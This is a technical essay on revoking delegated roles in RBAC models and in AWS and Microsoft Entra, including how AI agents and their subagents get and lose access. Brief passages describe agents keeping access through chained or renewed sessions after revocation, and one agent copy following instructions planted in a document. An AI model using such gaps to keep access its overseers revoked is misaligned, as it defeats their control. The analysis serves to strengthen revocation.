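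The lazy algorithm performs only the first step immediately. When Mark next tries to activate PC1, the system follows his path back through Cathy to John and checks each membership. Cathy's membership is no longer valid, so the system refuses the request and removes Mark from PC1. Lewis stays in the records until he tries to activate the role.

Zhang and colleagues consider eager enforcement difficult in a distributed system because of its computational complexity. The amount of computation depends on how the system finds the people below Cathy. Their 2001 paper describes searching the whole table of delegations, but a system that stores links from each delegator to the recipients could search only the branch below her.

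In the table of limits, a tree with five recipients for each delegator and a depth of three contains 155 delegated memberships. Revoking a first-level membership affects 31 of them, counting the revoked membership, the five directly below it and the 25 below those. The table counts one lookup for each membership the system examines, including the original membership at the root.

| Method | Lookups for the revocation | Lookups for each activation |
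|---|---|---|
| Eager, searching every path | 585 | 1 |
| Eager, following links down the tree | 31 | 1 |
| Lazy | 1 | 2 to 4 |

If all 155 members activate their roles once a day, activations require 155 lookups under eager enforcement and 585 under lazy enforcement. Lazy enforcement then takes less computation than eager enforcement that searches every path, even with one revocation a day. It takes less than eager enforcement that follows links only if there are more than about 14 revocations of this size a day. Most organisations probably activate roles far more often than they revoke them, so saving computation is, on its own, a weak reason to choose lazy enforcement.

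A better argument for lazy revocation is that it changes only one record. If the records are on several servers, an eager cascade has to reach every server that stores part of the branch, and one failed connection could leave Mark in the role. With lazy revocation, however, when Mark activates the role, his server must check whether Cathy's and John's memberships are still valid. If it cannot reach the server that holds those records, it must risk either refusing a legitimate user or admitting a revoked one.

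Lazy enforcement also better handles delegations made during a revocation. Suppose Mark delegates PC1 to Nina while an eager system is working through the tree. If the system has already listed the people below Mark, it may miss Nina unless it blocks new delegations until it has finished. A lazy system would find the broken path when she first tried to use the role.

### Delayed removal and renewed delegations

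Leaving revoked members in the records can also let them regain a role without a new delegation. Suppose John revokes Cathy's membership in PL1 with cascading on Monday, then delegates PL1 to her again on Wednesday after clearing her of misconduct. Mark has been away and tries to activate PC1 on Thursday. Under the 2001 version, the system finds (Cathy, PL1) in UAD, so Mark's old path is valid again and he gets the role back. An eager system would have removed him on Monday.

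Rule 8 in the 2003 version could cause the opposite mistake. Under this rule, the system checks whether any membership in the path has been revoked with cascading. If the system stores Monday's revocation under the pair (Cathy, PL1), it will block Mark, but it may also treat Cathy's new membership as revoked. Both errors arise because the old and new memberships have the same name. Giving each delegation its own identifier would let the system reject Mark's old path and accept Cathy's new one.

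A revoked membership that is still recorded in UAD can also block a useful delegation. If Deloris wants to delegate PC1 to Mark before he has tried to activate the role, a system that only searches UAD will find that he is already a member and refuse her request. The system should first check his old delegation path and remove the membership if the path is broken.

### Sessions that are already open

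Zhang and colleagues claim that lazy enforcement does not permit timing attacks, which exploit the delay between a revocation and its enforcement. They argue that the system checks the delegation path when a user activates the role. This is correct for a new activation, but Mark may have activated PC1 before the revocation.

Suppose Mark opens a session at 9:00 and activates PC1. The system checks his path, which is valid. At 9:10 John makes a cascading revocation of Cathy. At 9:20 Mark asks to read a project file. Rule 4, which decides such requests, is:

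`allow(u, r, p, s) ← active(u, r, s) & in(p, permissions(s))`

The access check tests whether user `u` has role `r` active in session `s` and whether permission `p` is among the session's permissions. It does not examine UAD or the delegation path. Unless some other part of the system has deactivated PC1, Mark can still read the file until the session ends. If sessions last eight hours and the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in one, he keeps access for four more hours on average and eight at most.

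The claim is therefore too strong. Eager enforcement has the same weakness if it only deletes memberships, because deleting (Mark, PC1) from UAD does not change the roles active in Mark's session. The same applies to Cathy, whose own membership is deleted immediately under both approaches. The police prototype notifies both users in a revocation, waiting until the next login for those who are offline, so if Cathy is online, she could learn that she has lost PL1 while it is still active in her session.

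RBDM0 does not address what happens to a session in which a revoked role is still active, because Barka and Sandhu leave sessions out of the model. The NIST standard for role-based access control lets the implementer choose whether to let the session finish normally, terminate it or deactivate the role within it.

One remedy is to check the path whenever a member uses a permission. Mark's path contains three memberships, so 200 requests in a day would need 600 lookups instead of the three for a single activation. Another remedy is to close the affected sessions when the role is revoked. RDM2000 already has functions that return a user's sessions and the roles active in each one, but a lazy system would first have to search the branch below Cathy to find that Mark and Lewis are affected. Lazy enforcement postpones that search.

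Rechecking only the delegated roles active in open sessions would take less computation. With 40 such roles and a maximum depth of three, a revocation would need at most 160 additional lookups. Members who were not logged in would still go through the usual check when they next activated the role.

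## What revoking a role leaves undone

Revoking a role only deletes memberships, even when it takes effect immediately and closes every open session. The user may keep other roles that he received only because he had the revoked one, and an officer may give him the revoked role again the next day.

### Conditions tested only once

In ARBAC97, an officer can assign a user to a role only if the user satisfies a prerequisite condition. The system tests this condition only when the assignment is made. Sandhu and colleagues call prerequisites "enabling conditions" and distinguish them from invariants, which would have to stay true for as long as the membership lasted.

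One of their examples uses the stricter assignment policy for the engineering department, under which a user must be in the department (ED) but not a quality engineer (QE1) to be assigned to production engineer (PE1). This condition is written ED ∧ ¬QE1. Alice, a project security officer, assigns Bob to PE1. A department security officer, who may assign any member of ED to either role, later adds him to QE1. Bob no longer meets the condition for PE1, but he stays in the role.

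Sandhu and colleagues think this is the right result. The two roles are mutually exclusive only for assignments Alice makes, and the other officer has more authority than she does. If the organisation wants nobody to hold both roles, it needs a constraint, which applies to every assignment, whoever makes it.

### Leaving a department slowly or at once

In the second example, the revoked role is a prerequisite for another role. Alice makes Bob a production engineer (PE1) because he belongs to ED. Charles, a senior security officer, later revokes Bob from ED. According to Sandhu and colleagues, whether Bob should also lose PE1 depends on why Charles revoked him. If Bob has to leave the department, Charles should use strong revocation, which also removes him from every role senior to ED. With weak revocation, Bob can finish his work and leave once the project officers have removed him from their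 roles.

The weak revocation does not negate Bob's prerequisite, although Sandhu and colleagues say it does. Their definition of a condition counts implicit membership, and PE1 is senior to ED, so Bob, as a member of PE1, still passes a test for ED. The same is true whenever the new role is senior to the one the condition requires, which they expect to be the usual case.

This makes a gradual departure awkward, because Bob still counts as a member of ED and officers can keep giving him engineering roles. Suppose the officer for Project 2 makes him an engineer there on Thursday, and Alice removes him from PE1 on Friday. Bob is still in the department, so Charles's revocation has achieved nothing so far.

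As a remedy, Sandhu and colleagues suggest a role called EF, for "engineering frozen". Every rule for assigning users to engineering roles then requires that the user not be in EF. When Charles revokes Bob from ED, he also puts Bob in EF, and from then on Bob can lose engineering roles but not gain them.

| Charles's action | Bob's access now | New engineering roles | When Bob is out |
|---|---|---|---|
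| Weak revocation from ED | Unchanged, through PE1 | Any project officer can add them | When he has lost every engineering role |
| Weak revocation and EF | Unchanged, through PE1 | None | When he has lost every engineering role |
| Strong revocation from ED | Loses all engineering roles | None until a senior security officer returns him to ED | At once |

It is safer to keep EF outside the hierarchy and let only senior security officers add and remove its members. If EF were between ED and the director's role, the director would be an implicit member of EF and therefore frozen. The department security officer could also lift the freeze, because EF would fall within that officer's revocation range.

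### A transfer that triggers nothing

Zhang and colleagues took RDM2000's prerequisite conditions from ARBAC97 but wanted a different result. They write that Mark, whom Cathy made a collaborator on Project 1 (PC1), should lose that role "immediately" if he transfers to another division.

The RDM2000 rules do not appear to revoke a delegated role when its holder stops meeting the prerequisite. Rule 5 checks Mark's prerequisite when Cathy delegates to him. Rules 6 to 10 cover revocation by the delegator's request, grant-independent request, cascade, strong revocation and expiry, but none of them refers to the prerequisite. If Mark became eligible through his role as a participant officer in Project 2 (PO2) and an officer revokes that role, he remains a collaborator until Cathy or someone else with the authority learns of the change and revokes the delegation.

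The gap matters more here than in the engineering department because PC1 is not senior to PO2. Mark therefore does not keep PO2 implicitly, and he no longer meets the prerequisite.

An organisation could add a rule that revokes a delegated membership when its condition becomes false, but it would first have to decide which condition to test. Several can_delegate rules may authorize the same delegation, and although one is enough, the delegation relation does not record which one the engine used. A workable rule would remove Mark only if no current can_delegate rule would allow Cathy's delegation to him. A system with lazy enforcement could make this test when Mark activates PC1, since it already checks his delegation path then.

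RBDM0 has the same problem in a simpler form. Bob can receive the professor role because he holds the secretary role, which Barka and Sandhu call his supporting role. They ask, but do not answer, what should happen to a delegate who loses his original membership in the supporting role. They add that the difficulties grow with the number of supporting roles. For example, if Bob is both a secretary and a teaching assistant, either role makes him eligible, so losing one should perhaps change nothing.

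When Bob stops being a secretary, nothing in the basic model removes (Bob, professor) from the delegated memberships. This problem is raised under grant-dependent revocation, but it applies equally to the basic model. Bob does lose the professor role eventually, because every delegation in RBDM0 has a duration.

### Granting the role again

*Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) defines what a revocation changes in URA97, the part of ARBAC97 that assigns users to roles. If an officer successfully revokes user u from role r, the new user assignment is UA′ = UA − {(u, r)}, and everything else stays the same, including the rules for assigning users.

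Suppose Alice finds Bob misusing test results and revokes his membership of PE1 at 9:00. At 9:30 Erin, another security officer for Project 1, sees that the project is short of a production engineer and assigns Bob to PE1. The basic policy requires only membership of ED, which Bob still has, so the assignment succeeds. UA is now the same as it was before 9:00 and has no record of Alice's decision.

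Strong revocation from ED makes it harder for Bob to return, because Erin cannot reinstate him until a senior security officer puts him back in ED. But this adds only one step, and the senior officer may know no more about the misuse than Erin did.

A user can regain a delegated role in the same way. RDM2000 bars delegation to an existing member, so revoking Mark from PC1 makes it possible to delegate the role to him again.

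A lasting ban requires more than deletion. Hagström and co-authors distinguish revocations that delete a permission from negative revocations, which record a denial. Zhang and colleagues leave negative authorization out of RDM2000. In ARBAC97, an organisation can build a substitute modelled on EF by creating a role for people barred from PE1 and adding a condition to every rule for assigning PE1 that the user not be in the barred role. The ban fails if the organisation omits the condition from one rule, or if an officer removes Bob from the barred role.

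### Revocation that creates eligibility

Removing Bob from a role can make him eligible for new permissions, although the removal itself grants none. This happens when the condition for assigning him to another role requires that he not be a member of the first. Suppose Bob is in ED and QE1. Under the stricter policy, Alice cannot make him a production engineer, but she has the authority to revoke him from QE1 and then assign him to PE1.

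The policy works if the department only wants to prevent anyone from having both sets of permissions at once. It is too weak to stop engineers from approving their own work, because Bob could make a component as a production engineer in March and inspect it as a quality engineer in April. To prevent that, the system would have to check his past roles as well as his present ones.

The stricter policy also allows Alice to promote anyone in both PE1 and QE1 to project lead (PL1), so even a temporary assignment that puts someone in both roles lets her promote them.

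1. Bob is a production engineer. The department security officer adds him to QE1 to cover for a colleague who is away for a week.
2. Alice sees that he now has both roles and promotes him to PL1.
3. At the end of the week, the department security officer revokes him from QE1.

Bob remains project lead. Because PL1 is senior to QE1, he also keeps the quality engineer's permissions, which he was meant to have for only a week. Alice cannot reverse the promotion, and the department security officer, who can, may not know about it. Neither officer violated the policy.

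Jha and colleagues use a bank to show how gaining one role can depend on the revocation of another. The loan officer and cashier roles are both senior to the employee role, and a constraint forbids anyone to be both a loan officer and a cashier. Andy administers the cashier role, Alice the employee role and Adam the loan officer role. Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer if Andy revokes him from cashier, Alice assigns him to employee and Adam assigns him to loan officer. Alice's step is presumably necessary because Carl was an employee only through the cashier role. Bob, a loan officer, cannot become a cashier unless Adam first revokes him from loan officer. If the bank can rely on Adam not to do so, the other administrators cannot make Bob a cashier.

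### Can a user ever reach a role?

A person can work this out by hand for a bank with three roles. The general problem, called user-role reachability, is to determine whether any sequence of assignments and revocations would make a particular user a member of a particular role, given the present memberships, the rules and a set of administrators who might act. Solving it also shows whether a revocation will last, since Bob is certain to stay out of PE1 only if PE1 is unreachable from his remaining roles.

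Removing someone from a role is much easier to analyse than assigning them to one. URA97 puts no conditions on revocation, so a group of officers can remove Bob from a role exactly when they have authority over each of his explicit memberships in that role and the roles senior to it. Checking this takes one pass through those memberships.

Jha and colleagues determined how hard it is to decide reachability for several kinds of policy. They assume that the role hierarchy and each role's permissions are fixed, and that the rules cannot change who belongs to the administrative roles. In the table, a conjunction is a condition whose parts are joined only by *and*, and exclusion constraints are rules such as the bank's ban on holding both the cashier and loan officer roles.

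| Prerequisite conditions | Revocation | Exclusion constraints | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Allowed | Allowed | PSPACE-complete |
| Conjunctions, with negation | Allowed | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Conjunctions, no negation | Allowed | Allowed | PSPACE-complete |
| Conjunctions, with negation | None | Allowed or none | NP-complete |
| Conjunctions, no negation | None | Allowed | NP-complete |
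| Conjunctions, no negation | Allowed | None | Linear time |
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Quadratic time |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, however long it takes. NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The complete problems are the hardest in each class. Nobody knows a fast method for solving either kind, and most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder.

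Revocation accounts for the difference between them. Without it, a user can only gain roles, so with 30 roles any useful sequence has at most 30 steps, and a computer can check a given sequence quickly. With revocation, the user can gain and lose the same role many times. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of 30 roles, and the shortest sequence that reaches the target may pass through a large share of them.

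Without negated conditions or exclusion constraints, an extra role never disqualifies anyone, so the analysis can leave out revocation and keep adding roles until no more are possible. The last row covers systems such as the Oracle database, which sets no prerequisites for assigning roles.

Using EF adds a negated condition to every engineering rule, but this need not put the department in one of the hard classes if only senior security officers control EF and the analysis assumes that they take no action. Bob's membership of EF then cannot change, so the computer can evaluate "not in EF" before the analysis starts. It cannot settle the exclusion between PE1 and QE1 in advance, because Alice can change both memberships herself.

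Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, also prove that reachability is PSPACE-complete. They derive some of their results from a connection with planning, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. They also study availability, or whether a group of administrators is unable to remove a user from a role.

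### How hard it is in practice

These results describe the worst cases, and many policies are easier to analyze. Jha and colleagues tested two existing programs, the model checker NuSMV and the logic programming system XSB, on a desktop computer. They first discarded rules that could never apply or were irrelevant to the target role. This cut one policy with 100 roles from 250 rules to 20, and both programs then solved it in under a second. Without this step, neither finished within 30 minutes.

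In another test, with 16 roles, the shortest route to the unsafe state had 22 steps. A route made only of assignments could have at most 16 steps, so this one must include revocations. An administrator would be unlikely to find it by reading the rules, but both programs found it in less than 0.2 seconds.

The number of relevant rules matters more than the number of roles. A policy with only 25 roles kept 57 of its 79 rules, and NuSMV needed 73 seconds while XSB ran out of memory after 17 minutes. The main test set has only seven policies, two that Jha and colleagues wrote by hand and five that they generated at random, so it gives limited evidence about the policies of real organisations. In *Efficient Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Stoller, Yang and colleagues instead developed algorithms for particular classes of policy that they considered useful in practice.

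Delegation between members makes the analysis harder because it breaks the assumption that administrative roles are separate from regular ones. Under that assumption, the computer has to track only the roles of the user in question. In RDM2000, members delegate while acting in regular roles, so whether Mark can become a collaborator may depend on whether Cathy is still a project lead, which may depend on John. For 100 users and 30 roles, the computer would have to track 3,000 possible memberships instead of 30.

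In *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato study administrative policies without this separation. Before their work, the only known method was to track every user, and they write that this produced too many states for tools to be effective.

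## How current systems give agents a role and take it back

ARBAC97, RBDM0 and RDM2000 were designed mainly for people. Organisations now also give permissions to AI agents, which NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously. An agent (the parent) may start other agents (its subagents) to do part of its work. A subagent that needs the same files or services as its parent can get access in three main ways.

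| What the subagent receives | How a service identifies it | How its access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the parent's credential | As the parent | Someone replaces or blocks the credential |
| A temporary session in a role | As a separate session of that role | The session expires, or an administrator blocks it |
| An identity of its own | As a separate agent | An administrator disables or deletes the identity |

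### A shared credential

The simplest method is to give every agent the same password-like key. An administrator creates the key and stores it in the parent agent's settings, and the parent passes it to each subagent. Each agent attaches the key to its requests. The service checks only the key, so a parent and ten subagents look like one caller.

An administrator withdraws access by replacing the key, which cuts off the parent and all its subagents together. The administrator can't cut off just one of them this way, and nobody knows how many copies of the key exist unless the parent has kept a record.

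A shared key can also bypass other controls. Organisations can write access policies for agents in Microsoft's identity service, but according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, these policies do not apply when an agent uses an API key to reach a resource. Similarly, in Amazon Web Services (AWS), revoking a role's sessions does not affect requests signed with a user's long-term key. AWS advises organisations to change such keys regularly or avoid them.

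### Temporary role sessions in AWS

A role in AWS has permissions, as in RBAC96, but people and programs take it on for a limited time instead of being listed as its members. Each period of use is a session with one role. It works as follows:

1. An administrator creates the role, attaches permissions to it and specifies in its trust policy who may take it on.
2. The agent asks AWS for the role and can request a duration.
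3. AWS issues temporary credentials, which work until the session expires.
4. The agent signs each request with these credentials, and AWS checks the permissions every time.

According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a session requested in this way lasts one hour by default. The agent can request any length from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between one and twelve hours.

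An agent can also use the credentials of one role to take on another, which AWS calls role chaining. A chained session can last at most one hour, and AWS rejects requests for longer ones. The limit applies to each session separately, so if the trust policy allows it, an agent can take on its current role again before the hour is up, and could presumably keep doing so indefinitely.

AWS has a stricter rule for people who switch roles in its web console. The new session lasts for the role's maximum duration or the time left in the person's sign-in, whichever is less. Someone ten hours into a twelve-hour sign-in gets two hours, even if the role allows five. The one-hour limit on chained sessions doesn't depend on the time left in the first session. An agent that chains to a second role five minutes before its first session expires could therefore keep the second role for 55 minutes after the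 first one expires.

Revoking a user's credentials in their employer's identity system does not end an AWS session that has already started. AWS gives the example of John Doe, who signs in through his employer's system and takes on a role at 8 a.m. for twelve hours. If the employer revokes his credentials at 9 a.m., he can still use the role until 8 p.m. An agent whose session started in the same way would presumably keep its role too.

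### Revoking active sessions

An administrator who cannot wait for a session to expire can open the role in the AWS console and choose "Revoke active sessions". According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this attaches a policy to the role that denies every action requested with credentials issued before a cutoff time, but it does not delete the credentials. Because AWS checks permissions at each request, an open session stops working once the policy takes effect. In RDM2000, by contrast, the rule for access requests does not recheck the user's membership during an open session.

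The revocation covers every session of the role issued before the cutoff. If 40 agents are using the role and one misbehaves, all 40 lose access and may lose unsaved work. The other 39 need new credentials to continue, and some command-line tools will keep using the old ones until someone clears their cache.

The misbehaving agent may also get new credentials. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, and revocation doesn't affect sessions that start after it. The administrator therefore has to remove the agent's right to take on the role as well as revoke its session. This is particularly important on AWS services that run programs, such as Lambda, because they renew credentials automatically, so an agent running there could regain access without doing anything.

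The 30 seconds allow for the time a policy change takes to reach AWS's regions, but AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy updates may take a few minutes. Suppose an update takes two minutes to reach one region, and after one minute an agent there uses its old session to start a new one in the same role. The new session starts after the cutoff, so the policy will not block it. The administrator can block it by revoking again, which moves the cutoff forward.

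Anyone with permission to attach policies to an AWS role can revoke its sessions, whether or not they started them. However, when a customer grants temporary access to an outside product provider, either the person who initiated the request or an administrator can end that access before it expires, according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*.

### Sessions obtained from other sessions

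Revocation by role and issue time does not follow the chain from a parent agent to its subagents. Suppose a parent takes on the Reader role at 9:00 for twelve hours. At 9:20 it starts three subagents and gives each one access in a different way. At 9:30 an administrator revokes Reader's active sessions.

| Agent | Credentials | Planned end | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Reader session from 9:00 | 21:00 | Blocked |
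| First subagent | Copy of the parent's credentials | 21:00 | Blocked |
| Second subagent | New Reader session from 9:20 | 10:20 | Blocked |
| Third subagent | New Writer session from 9:20 | 10:20 | Continues |

The second subagent loses access because it is using Reader, and it would lose access even if an unrelated agent had started it. The third subagent started from the parent's credentials but is using Writer, so the policy on Reader does not affect it. It can continue until 10:20, or longer if Writer's trust policy lets it renew the session.

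AWS describes this problem for human users, who may still have access through a second role after an administrator blocks their first session. The solution depends on whether the first session recorded a source identity, a label for whoever started it. AWS copies the label into every later session in the chain, and nobody can change it.

If the label is present, an administrator can deny every request that carries it. The denial must apply to all the roles in the chain, so AWS recommends an organisation-wide policy. That policy does not cover the organisation's management account, which needs a separate one. If the label is missing, the administrator has to list the roles the person might have reached and revoke the older sessions of each, which also interrupts everyone else using those roles.

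A system that starts agents could give each parent agent its own source identity. One rule would then stop the parent and all subagents whose sessions came from it. The rule could not stop only one subagent and any agents it had started, because every session in the chain has the same source identity. An administrator can also block a single session by its name, but the name can change at each step of a chain.

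| Basis for denying access | Sessions affected | Effect on chained sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Role and issue time | All older sessions of the role | Blocks them only if they use that role |
| Session name | Sessions of the role with that name | May miss them, because the name can change |
| Source identity | All sessions with that label | Blocks them if the denial applies to their roles |

Removing a permission from a role may not be enough to end access in any of these sessions. AWS also lets administrators attach a policy to a resource, such as a data store, that names who may use it. An agent named in that policy can keep using the resource after its role loses the permission, unless another policy explicitly denies access.

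### A separate identity for each agent

Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, has a dedicated type of account for AI agents, called an agent identity. Each one comes from a blueprint, which is a template that also holds the credentials for all the identities made from it. An agent gets access in five steps:

1. A developer or administrator creates a blueprint and adds credentials to it.
2. A service uses those credentials to create one or more agent identities.
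3. An administrator grants permissions to a particular agent identity or to the blueprint, which can pass them on to all its identities. An agent identity can also have Microsoft Entra roles.
4. When the agent needs a resource, it uses the blueprint's credentials to request an access token from Entra.
5. The agent presents the token to the resource, which validates it and decides whether to allow the request.

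Each token is for one resource. Entra checks an organisation's access policies when it issues a token, so a change to a policy may have no effect until the agent needs another one. AWS instead checks permissions every time an agent uses its credentials.

Microsoft gives the example of a retail system with three agents, for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. The agents share a blueprint because one team builds them and they run in the same environment, but each has its own identity, with its own permissions and log entries.

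If the supplier agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable its identity and leave the other two running. If the shared credentials leak, the administrator can disable the blueprint, which Microsoft says prevents all its agent identities from authenticating. Taking either action in the administration console requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that an agent's sponsor, the person accountable for it, can also disable it but cannot turn it back on.

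The blueprint groups agents by origin, not necessarily by which agent started them. Microsoft describes an orchestrator agent that assigns tasks to specialised workers, which may belong to other teams and run on other platforms. In that case it recommends separate blueprints, so that a leak in one group does not expose the others. Disabling the orchestrator's blueprint would then stop the orchestrator but leave the workers' identities active.

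### Blocking all agents at once

An organisation can also stop Entra from issuing tokens to any agent, without disabling agents individually. This requires three policies, because an agent can obtain a token in three ways.

| How the agent works | Whom the token is issued to | Policy that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in person | The person | Block users from signing in to agents |
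| As itself | The agent identity | Block all agent identities |
| Through its own user account, for example with a mailbox | The agent's user account | Block all agents acting as users |

A policy that blocks only agent identities does not block agents working on behalf of people. Microsoft's tokens have one field for who is acting and another for whom they are acting for, so a log can show that an agent read a file for a particular employee.

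Microsoft recommends running all three policies in report-only mode before enforcing them, even when responding to an incident. Report-only mode shows which agents would fail but leaves them running. An organisation could avoid this delay by testing the policies before an incident. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents with ordinary application accounts, which are harder to distinguish from other software.

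### Tokens an agent already has

Disabling an agent identity stops it from getting new tokens. Microsoft's instructions for disabling agents do not specify what happens to tokens Entra has already issued. If a resource accepts these tokens until they expire, the agent can keep using it until then. *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes*, by the training company Collab365, gives the normal lifetime as 60 to 90 minutes, though Microsoft would be a better source for this figure.

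Microsoft has a faster mechanism for software accounts in general. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, disabling or deleting an account, or detecting that it is at high risk, can revoke its access immediately. Collab365 puts the delay at minutes.

The mechanism covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as email and files, and the software's developer has to opt in. Entra stores an agent identity as a service principal, the type of account the mechanism covers, but Microsoft does not say whether the mechanism works for agent identities. An administrator should therefore test this before relying on it in an emergency.

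### Deleting a blueprint

If an administrator deletes a blueprint instead of disabling it, Microsoft automatically deletes all the agent identities made from it, along with any user accounts attached to them. The deletion cascades from a template to its copies rather than from a parent agent to its subagents.

The cascade runs in the background and may start hours or days after the administrator deletes the blueprint. The remaining identities presumably cannot get new tokens in the meantime, since their credentials were on the blueprint. Disabling the blueprint first would be safer, because Microsoft states that this prevents its identities from authenticating.

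The delay also affects recovery. An administrator can restore deleted objects for 30 days after deletion. If they restore the blueprint's account in the organisation before the background task runs, the agent identities are unaffected. If the task has already deleted the identities, they must restore each one individually.

### Temporary agents and large numbers

Microsoft also describes how an orchestrator can create a temporary agent identity at runtime for a short task. The identity inherits permissions from its blueprint, and the orchestrator deletes it when the session ends. A compromised identity can therefore do harm only while the task lasts, though Microsoft warns that creating one at runtime takes an unpredictable amount of time.

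This arrangement depends on the orchestrator to remove the temporary identity, which could remain if the orchestrator crashes first. Entra has a preview policy for unused identities, but it is slow. According to the change tracker, it notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

Temporary identities also count towards a limit. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities if the software creating them uses only its own permissions, not a signed-in user's. A deleted identity counts for another 30 days unless someone permanently deletes it sooner. A service that waited for automatic permanent deletion could therefore create only about eight temporary identities a day per blueprint.

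A large system could need far more. A company that ran 30,000 agents at once and gave each its own identity in this way would fill 120 blueprints, at 250 identities each.

Microsoft advises giving agents separate identities if they have different responsibilities or if an organisation needs to revoke them independently. It does not recommend a separate identity for every running agent, and several copies of the same agent can use one identity at the same time. For large numbers of short-lived tasks, Microsoft suggests sharing an identity and using session identifiers in the application to tell the tasks apart.

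This reduces administrative work but makes revocation less precise. If 500 copies share an identity and one of them starts following instructions planted in a document, disabling the identity stops all 500. Entra cannot stop only that copy, so the application that runs them would have to end that copy's process or refuse its requests.

### Standards and evidence

Standards bodies are still working on how agents should receive and pass on authority. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. It describes existing tools and sets out an agenda for problems that more autonomous agents will create. One section covers recursive delegation, in which agents delegate to further agents, and another covers authority that has to last while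 an agent works without its user present.

In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out considerations for a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The February 2026 paper is a draft for comment, so it does not bind anyone to a method of revocation. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026.

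NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and plans to release more material gradually, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a post based on the comments, NIST writes that many of the security problems with agents have affected identity systems for decades.

The delays that AWS and Microsoft give come from their own service descriptions, not from published tests. Neither company's instructions for revoking or disabling access give the time needed to stop a parent agent and all its subagents. Adding up the documented delays would not give that time, because a subagent may start another session before the revocation reaches it. A direct test would start a known number of subagents, revoke the parent's access and record the last successful request from any of them. It would need to outlast the longest session or token, because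 a subagent that is idle at first could still have working credentials.

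## Do the role rules fit agents that start other agents?

ARBAC97, RBDM0 and RDM2000 have no rule for a user that creates another user, so whether they fit AI agents depends on how a system records a subagent. It could record the subagent as a session of its parent's user, as a delegated member of the role, or as a member assigned by an administrator.

Suppose a company makes an agent, O, an original member of the analyst role, whose members may read customer records. At 9:00 O starts two subagents, A and B, to work on different regions. At 9:10 A starts A1 and A2 to do part of its work, and at 9:30 A finishes and exits. All five agents have had the analyst role's permissions, and four are still running.

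### Three ways to record a subagent

If subagents are sessions, the user assignment contains only one pair, (O, analyst), and all five agents run in sessions of user O. When A exits, its session closes and nothing else changes. If an administrator removes O from the role, every subagent should lose the role too, because none has a membership of its own. The system still has to close or recheck the open sessions, but it can find them all by looking up O.

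Nobody can revoke A1 alone. An operator can close A1's session, but O is still an analyst, so A1 can open another session if it has O's credentials. Each session can also activate any of O's roles, so if O has a more powerful role and starts A1 with only analyst active, A1 can still activate the other role later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for using agents across organisations, recommends narrowing authority at each delegation instead of letting subagents inherit broad permissions, but the model cannot enforce this when the agents are sessions of one user.

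Constraints do work better when subagents are sessions. If nobody may be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, the ban covers O and all its subagents together, because they count as one user. If the subagents are separate members, A could have one role and B the other, and together they could commit the fraud the rule is meant to prevent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which one copy of an agent keeps the right to read sensitive data and another keeps the right to send data outside. Each copy stays within its own limits, but together they can do something nobody authorized.

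If subagents are delegated members, O is the only original member and the other four are in UAD. The delegation relation records that O delegated the role to A and B, and that A delegated it to A1 and A2. Each agent has its own place in the tree, so someone can revoke one agent or one branch. But RDM2000 has no rule that ends a membership when a program stops, so after A exits, it remains an analyst until its delegation expires or someone revokes it.

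In the third version, an administrator, or a service acting in an administrative role, assigns each of the five agents to analyst. All five are therefore original members, and the user assignment does not show which agent started which. If the administrator removes O, the other four keep the role. This suits a subagent with a lasting job, such as watching an account its parent set up, because the organisation still needs the work after the parent has gone. It is riskier for a helper that exists only for its parent's task.

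Sandhu and colleagues leave creating and deleting users out of ARBAC97 and treat it as a central task. That is reasonable for employees, who join through a personnel office. With agents, the central service would have to create a user whenever one agent started another and delete one whenever an agent exited.

| Event | Subagents as sessions | Subagents as delegated members | Subagents as assigned members |
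|---|---|---|---|
| A exits | A's session closes | A's membership remains | A's membership remains |
| An operator wants to remove only A1 | No revocation does this | O can do it with grant-independent authority | An administrator can do it |
| An operator wants to remove A, A1 and A2 | No revocation does this without removing O and B | O can do it with one cascading revocation | An administrator can do it with three revocations |
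| An administrator removes O | The subagents lose the role when their sessions close | RDM2000 does not specify the result | The subagents keep the role |

### Revoking the role after A has exited

All the types of revocation apply to delegated members. Suppose O delegated the role to A for one hour, and A delegated it to A1 and A2 for two hours each. A's delegation ends at 10:00 and theirs end at 11:10. The table shows what could happen after A exits at 9:30, assuming that the authority to make grant-independent revocations belongs to agents earlier in the delegation path, and that whoever makes a noncascading revocation takes over the removed agent's delegations.

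| Action | Remaining members | Who can revoke A1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | O, A, B, A1, A2 | Nobody under the grant-dependent rule, O under the grant-independent rule |
| O tries a grant-dependent revocation of A1 | O, A, B, A1, A2 (the request fails) | As above |
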